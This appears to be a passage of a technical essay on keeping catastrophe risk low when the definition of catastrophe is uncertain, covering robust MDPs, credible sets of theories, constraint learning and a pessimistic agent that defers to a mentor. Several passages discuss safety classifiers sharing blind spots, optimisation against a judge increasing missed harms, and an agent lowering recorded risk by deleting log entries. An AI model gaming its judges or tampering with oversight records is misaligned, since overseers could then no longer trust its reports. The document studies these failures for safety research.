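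Suppose a policy vents half of the chlorine in spring. In 2% of years the gas injures seventy people, and the plant then shuts until the next year. In the other years, the plant discharges the rest into the river in autumn, which kills the fish one time in 49. Since 0.98 × 1/49 = 0.02, the fish die in another 2% of years, and never in a year when people are injured.

| Judge applied | Risk from step 1 (spring) | Risk from step 2 (autumn) | Risk for the year |
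|---|---|---|---|
| A throughout | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| B throughout | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Worst judge at each step | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Solving the Bellman equation backwards uses B in autumn, which gives V = 1/49, and then A in spring, which gives 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 1/49 = 0.04. If the tolerance is 0.03, this stepwise method rejects a policy that both judges accept.

The error can grow with the number of judges. Suppose twelve judges each assessed a different month, each month had a 0.02 risk of catastrophe, and no two catastrophes could occur in the same year. The stepwise risk would be 0.24, twelve times the risk under any one judge.

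In these two cases, the stepwise figure equals the any-judge risk, so it is the right figure for an operator who fears that the correct judge is a hybrid. In general, it lies between the worst-judge risk and the any-judge risk. It is at least the worst-judge risk because an imagined opponent who may switch judges at every step can also keep the same one, and at most the any-judge risk because the opponent can get a history marked only if some judge would mark it.

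The stepwise method can also remove the benefit of randomising. Suppose the agent chooses how to dispose of the chlorine and the result follows in the same step. Iyengar's version of the method, like Nilim and El Ghaoui's, picks a separate worst case for each action, so it applies B to the river and A to the stack. The river, the stack and a coin toss between them then all have a risk of 0.04, and the tank looks best at 0.025. A later version requires one worst case for all the actions available in a state, which keeps the coin toss's risk at 0.02. Grand-Clément explains that the opponent chooses the worst case after seeing the agent's action in the first version and before seeing it in the second.

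He also proves that an opponent who can choose again at every step, after seeing the state, is exactly as powerful as one who chooses once from the smallest rectangular set containing the original. This set can be far larger than the original. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares a ball with the box around it. The ball fills 79% of the box in two dimensions but only about 0.25% in ten. Most of the box lies near its corners, where many probabilities take extreme values at once, and Kumar and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely in practice. The objection to using the larger set is stronger with judges, because if one judge in the original set is correct, the extra combinations in the larger set can't occur at all.

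### What happens without rectangularity

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. Grand-Clément presents a proof in which the agent makes no choices and moves at random around a map of n towns, earning 1 each time it is in its home town. The opponent sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of leaving each town must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities of arriving there.

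The opponent wants to keep the agent away from home for as long as possible, but the condition on arrivals limits the average round trip to n steps. The opponent can make every round trip that long, which is the worst case for the agent, only if the map has a tour that visits every town once before returning home. Anyone who could compute the worst case could therefore tell whether a map has such a tour, which is an NP-hard problem.

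*Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that rectangular uncertainty sets are the only ones that work with a Bellman equation for every choice of rewards. A few others work if the reward does not depend on the next state. In one type, every transition probability is a weighted mixture of a few underlying factors, and the opponent chooses each factor independently. But for each of these other sets, there is a rectangular set that gives every policy the same worst case, so using them does not make the assessment any less pessimistic.

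Other methods may work where Bellman equations fail. Kumar and colleagues study uncertainty sets that are balls around a best estimate, which limit the total error across all states. They point out that the NP-hardness proof they examine relies on sets with many linear constraints, while a ball has only one constraint. They split the ball into infinitely many rectangular sets and derive a method for finding a given policy's worst case, which did much better than brute force in their experiments. They call these problems potentially tractable, but they don't prove that a fast algorithm exists. They also assume that the ball is small enough for every point in it to be a valid set of probabilities.

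The linear program for judges avoids these difficulties, even though the judge set is not rectangular. Grand-Clément explains that uncertain rewards are easier to handle than uncertain transitions because a given policy's expected reward is linear in the reward function, while transition probabilities are multiplied together over many steps. Judges that share an environment differ only in how they mark its histories, so they belong to the easier case. Treating them as arbitrary environments would lose this linearity.

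### When the environment is uncertain too

The operator may have several candidate environments as well as several judges. Three environments and two judges make six pairs, and the policy must have a risk of at most δ under every pair. Raskin and Sankur introduced a model for this kind of problem, the multiple-environment Markov decision process, which has one set of states and actions but several possible sets of transition probabilities. One policy has to work in all the environments. Their example is a course of treatment that must suit two groups of patients when doctors can't tell which group a patient belongs to.

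In this model the environment is unknown but fixed, so the agent can learn about it, for example by trying one of two actions and then staying with whichever works. The agent loses this advantage if the worst case is chosen separately at each step. Grand-Clément shows that if the better action can change at each step, past results are useless and the agent can guarantee only a 50% chance of choosing it each time. Raskin and Sankur criticize methods that treat each round as independent for the same reason, calling their guarantees overly pessimistic.

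Learning requires memory, sometimes an unlimited amount. Raskin and Sankur describe an agent that repeats an action whose outcomes have different frequencies in two environments. The repetitions end at a random point, and the agent must then choose between two final actions, each of which succeeds in only one of the environments. The best policy chooses the action that succeeds in whichever environment makes all the outcomes so far more probable. This requires keeping a count that can grow without limit, so no policy with finite memory does as well.

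When it is possible to come close to certain success, finite memory is enough. They show that a memory of order (1/η²) · log(1/ε) suffices to bring the probability of failure down to ε in both environments, where η is the smallest difference between the corresponding probabilities in the two environments. If η is ten times smaller, the environments are harder to tell apart and this bound is a hundred times larger.

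### How hard the problem becomes

A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. All known algorithms for such problems can take exponential time. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

*A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) studies whether a single policy can satisfy a Rabin objective with probability 1 in every environment. A Rabin objective is defined by pairs of state sets, each with a smaller set inside a larger one. An endless run satisfies the objective if, for at least one pair, it eventually stays inside the larger set and visits the smaller one infinitely often. Never raising a flag is a simple example. Deciding whether such a policy exists is PSPACE-complete, but takes polynomial time if the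 number of environments is fixed.

The same question is undecidable for partially observable processes, in which the agent may never learn what state it is in. Suilen attributes the difference to the way information accumulates. An agent that is unsure which environment it is in can permanently rule one out when it sees something impossible there, so its list of candidates only gets shorter. An agent that can't see the state directly may work it out and then lose track of it again.

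Judges alone are much easier than environments when the tolerance is positive. Once an operator has built the product, the linear program handles any number of judges in polynomial time. With just two environments and one judge, by contrast, Raskin and Sankur prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a policy can reach given success probabilities in both, even if the process never returns to a state it has left. (Etessami and colleagues' problem, in which one policy must meet several requirements in a single known environment, has polynomial algorithms if the process stays in a target state once it gets there.)

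Two recent papers address the problem of approximating the lowest achievable risk. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doven and colleagues, 2025) first considers whether policies can bring the risk as close to 0 as desired in every environment. Deciding this is PSPACE-complete, and again takes polynomial time for a fixed number of environments. To show how this differs from achieving a risk of exactly 0, the paper describes a game in which the player must name the card missing from a deck. The player can draw a card, return it and reshuffle as often as desired, so waiting until all 51 remaining cards have appeared wins with probability 1. But in the game with a duplicated card from the previous section, the player can bring the chance of error as close to 0 as desired but never to 0.

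For risks that cannot be brought close to 0, Chatterjee and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates the best guarantee, but it may need doubly exponential memory. Bordais and Raskin reduce this to polynomial memory if the input's probabilities are written in unary (as tally marks), and exponential memory otherwise. They first solve the problem for an agent that starts with probabilities for the environments and updates them as it observes. When an environment's probability becomes very small, the algorithm drops it, because a small change in these probabilities changes the best result by at most the same amount. They then search for the starting probabilities that give the worst result, and prove that this result equals the best guarantee across all the environments.

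The algorithm allows a margin of error. With a tolerance of 0.03 and a margin of 0.001, it returns yes if some policy has a risk of at most 0.03 in every environment, and no if every policy has a risk above 0.031 in at least one. In cases between these two, it may return either answer. An operator could avoid false approvals by setting the tolerance to 0.029.

The problem remains hard even if the policy must be simple. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine et al., 2026) studies tasks with a fixed number of steps. Finding the highest reward a policy can achieve in its worst environment is PSPACE-complete if the agent can use its whole history. If the agent can use only the latest observation and the current time step, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That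 is at least as hard as any problem in NP and no harder than PSPACE-complete problems.

Bovy and colleagues also consider environments that behave identically but give the agent different observations, as when an operator doesn't know which of two ways a sensor is wired. This uncertainty alone makes the problem PSPACE-complete. But if the agent observes nothing, the problem is NP-complete whether there is one environment or several. These are worst-case results, so the problem for a particular plant with a few environments may still be easy to solve.

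### General-purpose agents

All these methods need a finite model of the environment and a policy that the operator can calculate. Neither is available for a language-model agent that writes and runs its own programs. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show that verification of such agents has limits even when everyone agrees on what counts as dangerous. They call an agent unsafe if it ever runs a program that behaves exactly like one in a given class of dangerous programs.

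Their proof uses an agent that first runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. The agent is unsafe exactly when the harmless program finishes. No algorithm can tell in every case whether a program will finish (this is Turing's halting problem), so none can tell in every case whether such an agent is safe. For any proposed safety predictor, they also construct an agent that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what was predicted.

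This rules out a test that works for every agent, but an engineer could still prove that a particular agent is safe, or build one that is simple enough to check. The result also concerns runs of unlimited length, while the histories considered here last at most a year. Franco and Gershenson find that safety becomes decidable once the agent's context, the values it handles and its running time are limited. Deciding it is still PSPACE-complete, even given the agent's full description. They also prove that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together.

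An operator who can't calculate an agent's risk can still estimate it by testing. If 2,995 independent runs produce no catastrophe, the operator can be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.001. Every judge can be applied to the same records, so adding judges takes little extra work. If none of ten judges marks any of the 2,995 runs as a catastrophe, the operator can be equally confident that the any-judge risk, the probability that at least one judge marks a run, is below 0.001. No single judge's risk can be higher than the any-judge risk. These results apply only to the tested environment, and only if the agent behaves in live use as it did in the tests.

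## How is the set of judges chosen?

The methods in the previous section take the judge set as given. If the set leaves out the correct judge, a policy can satisfy every judge in it and still be dangerous. An operator can build the set from data, by keeping every judge that is still plausible given the data, or from examples of safe behaviour, by keeping every judge that would have allowed those examples. The operator can also write the set by hand, using legal definitions or expert opinion.

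### Coverage and the δ + η bound

If the set has coverage (it contains the correct judge), the true risk of any policy that passes is at most δ. This bound holds even if the set lacks the correct judge, as long as it contains a judge that marks everything the correct judge marks. For example, if the correct judge marks any year with more than 70 serious injuries, Judge A, whose threshold is 50, marks all of those years and some others, so the true risk is at most the risk under A.

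Now suppose that coverage fails with probability η. A catastrophe happens either when coverage holds, in which case its probability is at most δ, or when coverage fails, in which case its probability could be as high as 1. So

P(catastrophe) ≤ (1 − η) · δ + η ≤ δ + η

With δ = 0.03 and η = 0.05, the bound is 0.08.

The sum is meaningful only if η is a defensible probability. A statistical procedure that omits the correct judge in at most 5% of its uses provides one, but a list drawn up by a committee does so only if there is a record of how often such committees leave out the correct judge.

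The risk must also be at most δ in the cases where coverage holds, and this isn't guaranteed. Suppose the operator surveys local residents about which harms they consider catastrophic, and residents think of gas clouds mainly in stormy years. The survey then tends to produce a good judge set in the years when the stack is most dangerous. If the operator calculated the risk from average weather, the true risk in those years could exceed δ.

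Lowering δ, the risk allowed under each judge in the set, cannot make up for leaving out the correct judge. With η = 0.05, cutting δ from 0.03 to 0.001 still leaves a bound of 0.051. But if the operator uses the same set for many years, η is added only once, because a set that contains the correct judge in one year contains it in every year. Over ten years with δ = 0.001, the chance of any catastrophe is at most 0.05 + 10 × 0.001 = 0.06.

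### Judges that remain credible after the data

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, that member may be outvoted. If it instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, that probability is at least as high as the correct member's.

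Real theories are not all equally plausible, so the paper keeps only those that are credible enough. Each theory assigns probabilities both to observations and to harm, so it combines an environment with a judge. After seeing the data, one ranks the theories by posterior probability (their probability given the data). A theory stays in the set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. Here is an example with four theories and one proposed action:

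| Theory | Posterior | Posterior ÷ running total | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

With α = 0.05, theories 1 to 3 stay in the set, and the worst prediction is 0.04. With α = 0.01, theory 4 stays as well and raises the worst prediction to 0.3. The average prediction, weighted by the posteriors, is about 0.01.

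Proposition 4.5 of the paper shows how small α must be. If α is less than η times the prior probability of the correct theory, then with probability at least 1 − η the worst prediction in the set is at least the true probability of harm, for every action and at every time. Here η is the chance that this bound fails, which the paper writes as δ, and it is separate from the tolerance. If the correct theory has a prior probability of 0.01 and the operator accepts a failure chance of 0.05, α must be below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.

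The proof shows that data rarely lower the correct theory's probability by much. Suppose two theories start with a probability of ½ each. The correct one assigns a probability of 0.5 to an alarm, and the other assigns 0.25. The correct theory's probability rises to ⅔ after an alarm and falls to 0.4 without one. The inverse of that probability starts at 2 and becomes either 1.5 or 2.5, each with probability ½, so its average stays at 2. In general, the inverse never rises on average when the data come from the correct theory.

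For the correct theory's posterior probability to fall from 0.01 to 0.0005, its inverse would have to rise from 100 to 2,000. That inverse is never negative and never rises on average, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value. The correct theory therefore stays in the set with probability at least 0.95.

The proposition does not require independent observations, and it covers all times at once, so the operator does not incur η again with each new observation. It does require the correct theory to be among the candidates and to have a positive prior. The operator also needs a lower limit for that prior, which is hard to defend when the uncertainty is Knightian. But setting a lower limit requires less than specifying a full set of probabilities. For example, someone who lists 100 judges and gives each a prior of at least 0.01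 does not have to decide which are more likely.

A small α can make the set large. If the leading theory has a posterior of ½ and α = 0.0005, nearly 1,400 theories could qualify. Bengio and colleagues also warn that some simple theories may classify harmless actions as harmful no matter how much data arrives. In their experiment with a gambling machine that can explode, the safeguard rejected almost every action when α was small.

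The data narrow down the judges less than the environments, because judges that share an environment predict the same observations. If 100 judges share one known environment and each start with probability 0.01, they all stay in the set until the operator obtains observations that depend on the verdict, such as a regulator's rulings.

### Harm that occurred and harm on the record

Even those observations can mislead. Suppose theory O counts the injuries that really happen at the plant, while theory R counts the injuries entered in the plant's log. As long as the log is accurate, O and R predict the same entries, and their relative probability stays the same. If the log is inaccurate, R predicts its entries better than O does, so O loses probability even though it is the correct theory.

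An operator who kept only the most probable theory could therefore end up with R, under which an agent can reduce its risk by deleting entries. Bengio and colleagues propose keeping both O and R. The probability that both stay in the set until the log fails approaches 1 as α approaches 0. If O also counts tampering with the log as harm, taking the worst case over the set can rule out the first act of tampering, before any false entry has counted against O. This doesn't help if the log fails for another reason, such as a clerk's mistake.

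The bound applies to whatever event the operator defines as harm. If harm means injury at one step, a low probability at each step can still produce a high risk over the year. For example, if the probability is 0.1 at each of 25 steps, the chance of at least one harm is about 0.93. To control the risk of a catastrophic year, the operator should define harm as a catastrophic history and evaluate the whole policy.

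### Judges consistent with safe demonstrations

Past behaviour that everyone accepts as safe is evidence against strict judges. For example, if experienced operators have run a plant safely, whoever chooses the set can discard any judge under which those operators' policies would have been too risky.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, turn this idea into a method called CoCoRL. It describes each policy by its expected features, such as the expected amount of chlorine it vents. A constraint requires a weighted sum of these features to stay below a limit. The demonstrators may have had different, unknown goals, but they all satisfied the same unknown constraints. A judge with a tolerance fits this form if the features are the visit counts from the linear program, because the risk is a weighted sum of those counts.

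Suppose there are two features, the expected tonnes of chlorine vented in a year and the tonnes discharged into the river. On a graph with these as the horizontal and vertical axes, three demonstrated policies lie at (1, 1), (5, 1) and (1, 4). Their convex hull is the triangle with these corners, and every point in it is a weighted average of the three.

A new policy at (2, 2) lies inside the triangle, with weights of 5/12, 1/4 and 1/3 on the three corners, so its cost under any linear cost function is the same weighted average of the demonstrators' costs. None of their costs exceeds the limit, so the average doesn't either. The new policy is therefore safe under every linear constraint that the demonstrators satisfied, even though nobody has demonstrated it or identified the actual constraint.

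A policy at (4, 3) lies outside the triangle, so it could be unsafe. The true constraint might give vented chlorine a weight of 3 and discharged chlorine a weight of 4, with a limit of 19. The demonstrators' weighted totals are then 7, 19 and 19, while the new policy's is 24. The same argument works for any point outside the hull, because a line can always separate the point from the hull. Lindner and colleagues conclude that no larger set of policies can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions, even if each demonstrator chose the best permitted policy for their own goal.

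Those further assumptions can greatly affect which policies the method approves. A policy that releases no chlorine lies at (0, 0), which is also outside the triangle. The method cannot approve it, because the demonstrators may all have vented at least one tonne to avoid a dangerous build-up in storage. An operator who knows that releasing less is never worse could add every point below or to the left of the triangle.

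The choice of features also affects which policies are permitted. If the features are visit counts for every state, any policy that might enter a state no demonstrator entered lies outside the hull. Coarser features permit more policies, but they are safe to use only if the true cost depends solely on them.

In practice, one has to estimate the features from recorded runs, which adds another chance of failure. Suppose there are two features scaled from 0 to 1, one constraint and three demonstrators, and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. The paper's bound then requires about 4,100 runs of each demonstrated policy to ensure with 95% probability that a policy in the estimated hull exceeds the limit by at most 0.1. Halving that margin quadruples the number of runs.

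CoCoRL learned constraints in a driving simulator from demonstrations of left and right turns at a junction, then applied them to a car going straight on. The resulting policies were safe. Methods that inferred a reward from the same demonstrations usually avoided crashes but violated speed limits and the required distance from other cars when these conflicted with the new goal.

This evidence depends on the demonstrations being safe, and a clean record is weak proof of that. A policy with a 4% risk of catastrophe each year has about a two-in-three chance of going ten years without one. If the operator treats that policy as a safe demonstration, the method may discard the correct judge.

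Demonstrations can also reveal what is forbidden. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume we know what the demonstrators were trying to minimise. If a driver who wants the shortest journey takes a long route, every shorter route that meets the known constraints must violate an unknown one.

Often, too many constraints are consistent with the demonstrations to satisfy them all. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm in a cluttered home. Unless the demonstrations reveal every obstacle, no useful movement is safe under all the constraints that fit them. The paper's method therefore assigns probabilities to the constraints and limits the average chance of a violation, which gives up protection against the worst case.

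### A list of definitions or experts

An operator can also list the judges directly. The thresholds of 50 and 100 people in judges A and B are similar to those in the laws and drafts described earlier, and a river authority could supply the rule about fish.

Anyone who can add judges without restriction can block every policy by adding one that marks every history as catastrophic. If the plant's owner controlled the list, they could weaken the requirement without changing δ by leaving out judge B. The owner would then earn more, because policy 1 has the highest reward and no risk under judge A.

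One reasonable rule would let outsiders propose judges but test each judge on agreed cases. For example, a judge would have to classify a leak that killed a thousand people as a catastrophe, and last year's uneventful operation as not one. This would exclude absurd judges but keep those that differ on real disputes, such as whether killing fish counts as a catastrophe. A rival could still propose a judge that gets the agreed cases right and calls everything else a catastrophe, so somebody would have to assess the reasons for each proposal.

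Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that people should decide what counts as harm, because the decision is normative. In their design, people write the definition in ordinary language, and an AI system trained only to predict considers several interpretations of it. The system estimates a single probability of harm, so each interpretation counts in proportion to its probability, and an unlikely one does not automatically rule out an action. They do not claim to settle whether the designers have chosen the right definition, and they call this a very difficult question.

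### Judges with a shared blind spot

A long list of judges does not ensure coverage if they all miss the same harms. Multiplying their individual error rates gives a valid estimate of how often they all fail at once only if their errors are independent.

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tested a commercial safety judge called Jev, which estimates the probability that a response is harmful. Jev passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses in a test set as safe with at least 93% confidence. Two other safety classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, confidently missed 15 and 16 of those 30. Llama-Guard-3 would have missed about three if its errors had been independent of Jev's.

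Stronger models did little better on a separate sample. Jev confidently passed ten responses that people had labelled harmful, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them. Ten cases is a small number, and the two human annotators often disagreed. None of the ten was initially labelled harmful by both, so some of these misses may be borderline cases rather than clear failures.

A larger study gives a similar picture for a different task. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to classify how one sentence relates to another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. With k judges and an average correlation ρ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

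k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

For nine judges and ρ = 0.39, this is about 2.2. It could never exceed about 2.6, however many similar judges one added.

When every judge must be satisfied, the 51 shared errors are more informative than the 2.2 votes. One correct judge is enough to block an unsafe policy, but no way of combining the verdicts helps when all the judges are wrong together. Kohli's items test language, not safety, so 5.1% is not an estimate of η for a chemical plant, but it shows how badly an operator could underestimate η by assuming that the judges err independently.

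Using different models as judges only partly prevents shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that shared errors remained after changes of model family, prompt style and training seed. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that errors also persisted across groups of reward models, which score an AI's answers during training, and noted that worst-case sets built from preference data ignore uncertainty that comes from pretraining. If all the judges learned from similar text, they may share the same gaps, and taking the worst case among them would not fill those gaps.

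Training a model against a judge can increase the harm that the judge misses. When Lee and colleagues used Jev's pass or fail verdict as the reward, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs, although it fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's estimated probability instead. A test on ordinary responses may therefore understate how often an optimised agent produces harms that every judge misses.

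*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that estimating this shared risk requires information from outside the group of evaluators. For the plant, that information could come from groundwater samples, hospital records or an audit by people who have not seen the judges' verdicts. Judges that use different evidence may also share fewer errors. In the study by Setia and colleagues, one judge read the record and another inspected the files. About 14% of the harms were missed by both, compared with the 9% expected if their errors had been independent. That gap is much smaller than the one between Jev and the other classifiers, though the tasks were different.

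### Larger sets for higher stakes

None of this determines how many doubtful judges to include. Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, finds the same gap in theories of choice under unknown probabilities, which explain how to act on a given set of probability estimates but rarely what should determine the size of that set. Insurers cannot cover every plausible model, because the reserves needed could make insurance too expensive to sell. One assessment of hurricane losses in Florida used 972 models.

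Bradley builds on work by the decision theorist Brian Hill, who proposed that people should require more confidence when more is at stake. Bradley arranges the estimates in nested sets, with the best-supported ones in the smallest. A larger set gives more confidence that a decision will hold up but supports less precise conclusions. Scientists rank the sets, and the decision-maker chooses how much confidence to require.

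An insurer then needs a highest acceptable probability of ruin, κ, and a required level of confidence, γ. The insurer takes the smallest set of estimates that provides confidence γ and holds enough capital to keep the probability of ruin at or below κ under every estimate in the set. In Bradley's example, with κ = 0.2%, an insurer who considers three loss estimates must hold about $10 million, while one who uses a single estimate needs $8 million.

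For judges, κ corresponds to the tolerance δ, and γ plays a role similar to 1 − η. But γ, Bradley's confidence, reflects the amount and quality of the evidence and need not be a probability. An operator can use γ to decide which judges to include, but cannot add 1 − γ to δ.

At the plant, the smallest set might contain only judge A, and the next might contain both A and B. Adding B lowers the best permitted reward from 10 to 8 when δ = 0.02. Under Hill's approach, the operator would use the larger set when more chlorine is involved.

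Applying this to judges is circular, because the stakes depend on what counts as a catastrophe. By A's standard, a discharge that could kill every fish in the river puts nothing at stake, so the operator would see no reason to add B. The operator could avoid this by measuring the stakes with the largest set of judges, or with a physical quantity such as tonnes of chlorine. The quantity should be a total for the whole year. Otherwise an agent could split one large discharge into many small ones, each of which needs to satisfy only judge A.

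## Can an agent avoid catastrophes that nobody has specified?

In theory, an agent will probably never be the first to cause a given catastrophe, even one nobody has described to it, if it plans for the worst among its most probable models of the world and hands over to a trusted mentor when every plan looks bad enough. But computing such an agent exactly is infeasible, and the mentor could still cause the catastrophe.

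### The pessimistic agent

The methods in the previous section require someone to list the candidate judges or define a family of them. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) avoids this step. Its agent starts with a countable set of world-models, each a candidate environment that also predicts the agent's rewards. The agent gives every model a prior probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

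At each step, the agent adds models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold β. (Bengio and colleagues' credible set instead compares each theory with those ranked above it.) A policy's value under a model is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across the models it has kept.

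Suppose the plant's agent could switch to a new catalyst and has four models, with posteriors of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. The current process has a value of 0.6 under all four. The catalyst has a value of 0.9 under the first two and 0.1 under the others. With β = 0.85, the agent keeps only the first two models and switches. With β = 0.95, it also keeps the third, so the catalyst's worst-case value is 0.1 and the agent stays with the current process. An agent that averaged over all four models would switch, because the catalyst's average value is 0.82.

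### When the agent asks its mentor

An agent this cautious would rarely explore, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent keeps a second set of models, which describe how the mentor chooses actions, and updates them whenever the mentor acts.

To decide whether to ask, the agent samples one world-model and one mentor-model from its posteriors. It computes X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world from now on, and compares it with Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy. The agent asks when X exceeds Y by more than a random positive amount Z. For example, if X is 0.9, Y is 0.6 and Z is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent asks with probability 0.15.

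The agent also asks whenever Y = 0, which means that for every policy, at least one of the models it has kept predicts no further reward. The safety proof depends on this rule. Cohen and Hutter assume that the real environment always gives at least some small positive reward, and they show that Y = 0 then occurs only finitely often.

### Why the agent respects precedent

Let μ be the true environment and let E be an event, such as the agent venting chlorine while the wind blows towards the street. The proof uses a model μ_E that is identical to μ until E first happens, and then gives zero reward forever. The agent's set of models only has to include μ_E, and nobody has to tell the agent which model it is.

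Until E happens, μ and μ_E assign the same probability to everything the agent observes, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their posterior weights unchanged. If μ_E starts with a fifth of the weight of μ, the ratio stays at one fifth.

Suppose the agent has kept μ_E and E has not yet happened. Any policy that would cause E with its next action has a value of 0 under μ_E, so its worst-case value is 0. If another policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers that one. If none does, Y = 0 and the mentor chooses the action. Either way, the agent does not cause E itself.

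The agent can therefore fail only if μ_E drops out of the top models. This cannot happen while the posterior of μ_E is above 1 − β, because the posteriors of all the other models then sum to less than β.

The last step uses the inequality used for the credible set to show that the posterior of μ has at most a 1-in-k chance of ever falling to 1/k of its prior. Cohen and Hutter liken the inverse of the posterior to the price of a share in a fair bet. If the chance were higher, one could profit on average by buying at the start and selling once the price had risen k-fold.

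Until E happens, the posterior of μ_E falls in step with that of μ. Write w(μ_E) for the prior weight of μ_E. Setting k = w(μ_E) / (1 − β) gives

P(the agent is the first to cause E) ≤ (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

Cohen and Hutter call this the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. It covers the agent's whole lifetime. If μ_E has a prior weight of 0.01 and the designers accept a failure chance of 0.05, then 1 − β must be 0.0005, so β must be 0.9995.

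### One bound for many judges

Each event E acts as a judge that marks a history once E has happened. Cohen and Hutter state the theorem for one event, but their proof covers a whole set of judges at once. The only unlucky occurrence in it is a collapse in the posterior of μ, which does not depend on E. Each judge's model keeps a fixed ratio to μ until its own event happens. If μ never falls far enough to push out the model with the smallest prior weight, it never falls far enough to push out the others. Therefore

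P(the agent is the first to cause any of the events) ≤ (1 − β) / (smallest prior weight of any judge's model)

With 50 judges whose models each have a weight of 0.01, and β = 0.9995, the chance of a catastrophe according to at least one judge is still at most 0.05. Adding up 50 separate bounds would give 2.5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The result covers only catastrophes that the agent causes itself.

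Large sets of judges still require a very small 1 − β, because their models must share a total prior weight of less than 1. With a million judges, the smallest weight is below one in a million, and 1 − β must be below 0.00000005 for the same guarantee. Complicated judges also require a smaller 1 − β. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program, if an event takes 20 more bits to describe, the required 1 − β is about a million times smaller.

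However, nobody has to write the judges down. For a given β, the guarantee covers every event whose model has enough prior weight, including events that no one has thought of. It might protect the fish even if the designers worried only about injured people. The covered events could include the agent taking an action that the mentor would never take. The mentor cannot cause that event and the agent probably won't cause it first, so it probably never happens.

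### How well the agent performs

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy is in the limit at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the chance that the agent asks the mentor for help falls to zero. Both results hold for any β between 0 and 1.

The proof relies on each model either coming to match the true environment's probabilities or losing its posterior weight. Eventually, all the models the agent keeps predict the results of its own actions almost correctly. If the mentor could still do noticeably better, the agent's probability of asking the mentor would not fall to zero. The agent would then learn what the mentor's actions lead to, and its worst-case estimate for acting that way would rise.

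The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and ½ for tails. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however close β is to 1, so raising β does not turn the agent into a copy of its mentor. An observer trying to decide whether the agent's choices come from a fair coin or a slightly biased one eventually becomes 99% sure of the bias. The observer would become that sure only with some small probability if the mentor made every choice.

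The same example reveals a weakness in the safety theorem. Let E be the event that the observer becomes 99% sure. If β is close enough to 1 and E is simple enough for the theorem to apply, the agent will probably not be the first to cause E. But E happens with probability 1, so the mentor must usually complete it. The agent's earlier choices bring the history close to E, and then an ordinary coin toss by the mentor causes it. A mentor who is safe when acting alone may therefore cause a catastrophe from a position the agent has created.

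Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent would still do better than a human mentor, because people very often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% likely to be real. This argument is less persuasive for a β of 0.9995 or higher, which the safety bound may require.

### Where the guarantee stops

The set of models must contain the true environment. Cohen and Hutter suggest using all computable models, which makes this assumption mild but the calculations infeasible. Their approximate algorithm plans ahead until discounting makes later steps negligible. If each step counts for 99% as much as the one before and the acceptable error is 0.01, it must plan 459 steps ahead. With 100 possible combinations of action, observation and reward per step, it has to evaluate 100⁴⁵⁹ histories.

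E must also be easy enough to detect. The theorem assumes that the agent's set contains every model that runs within certain limits on time and memory, and μ_E has to check for E at every step within those limits. If recognising a slow poisoning of the groundwater takes a simulation that exceeds them, the guarantee does not cover it.

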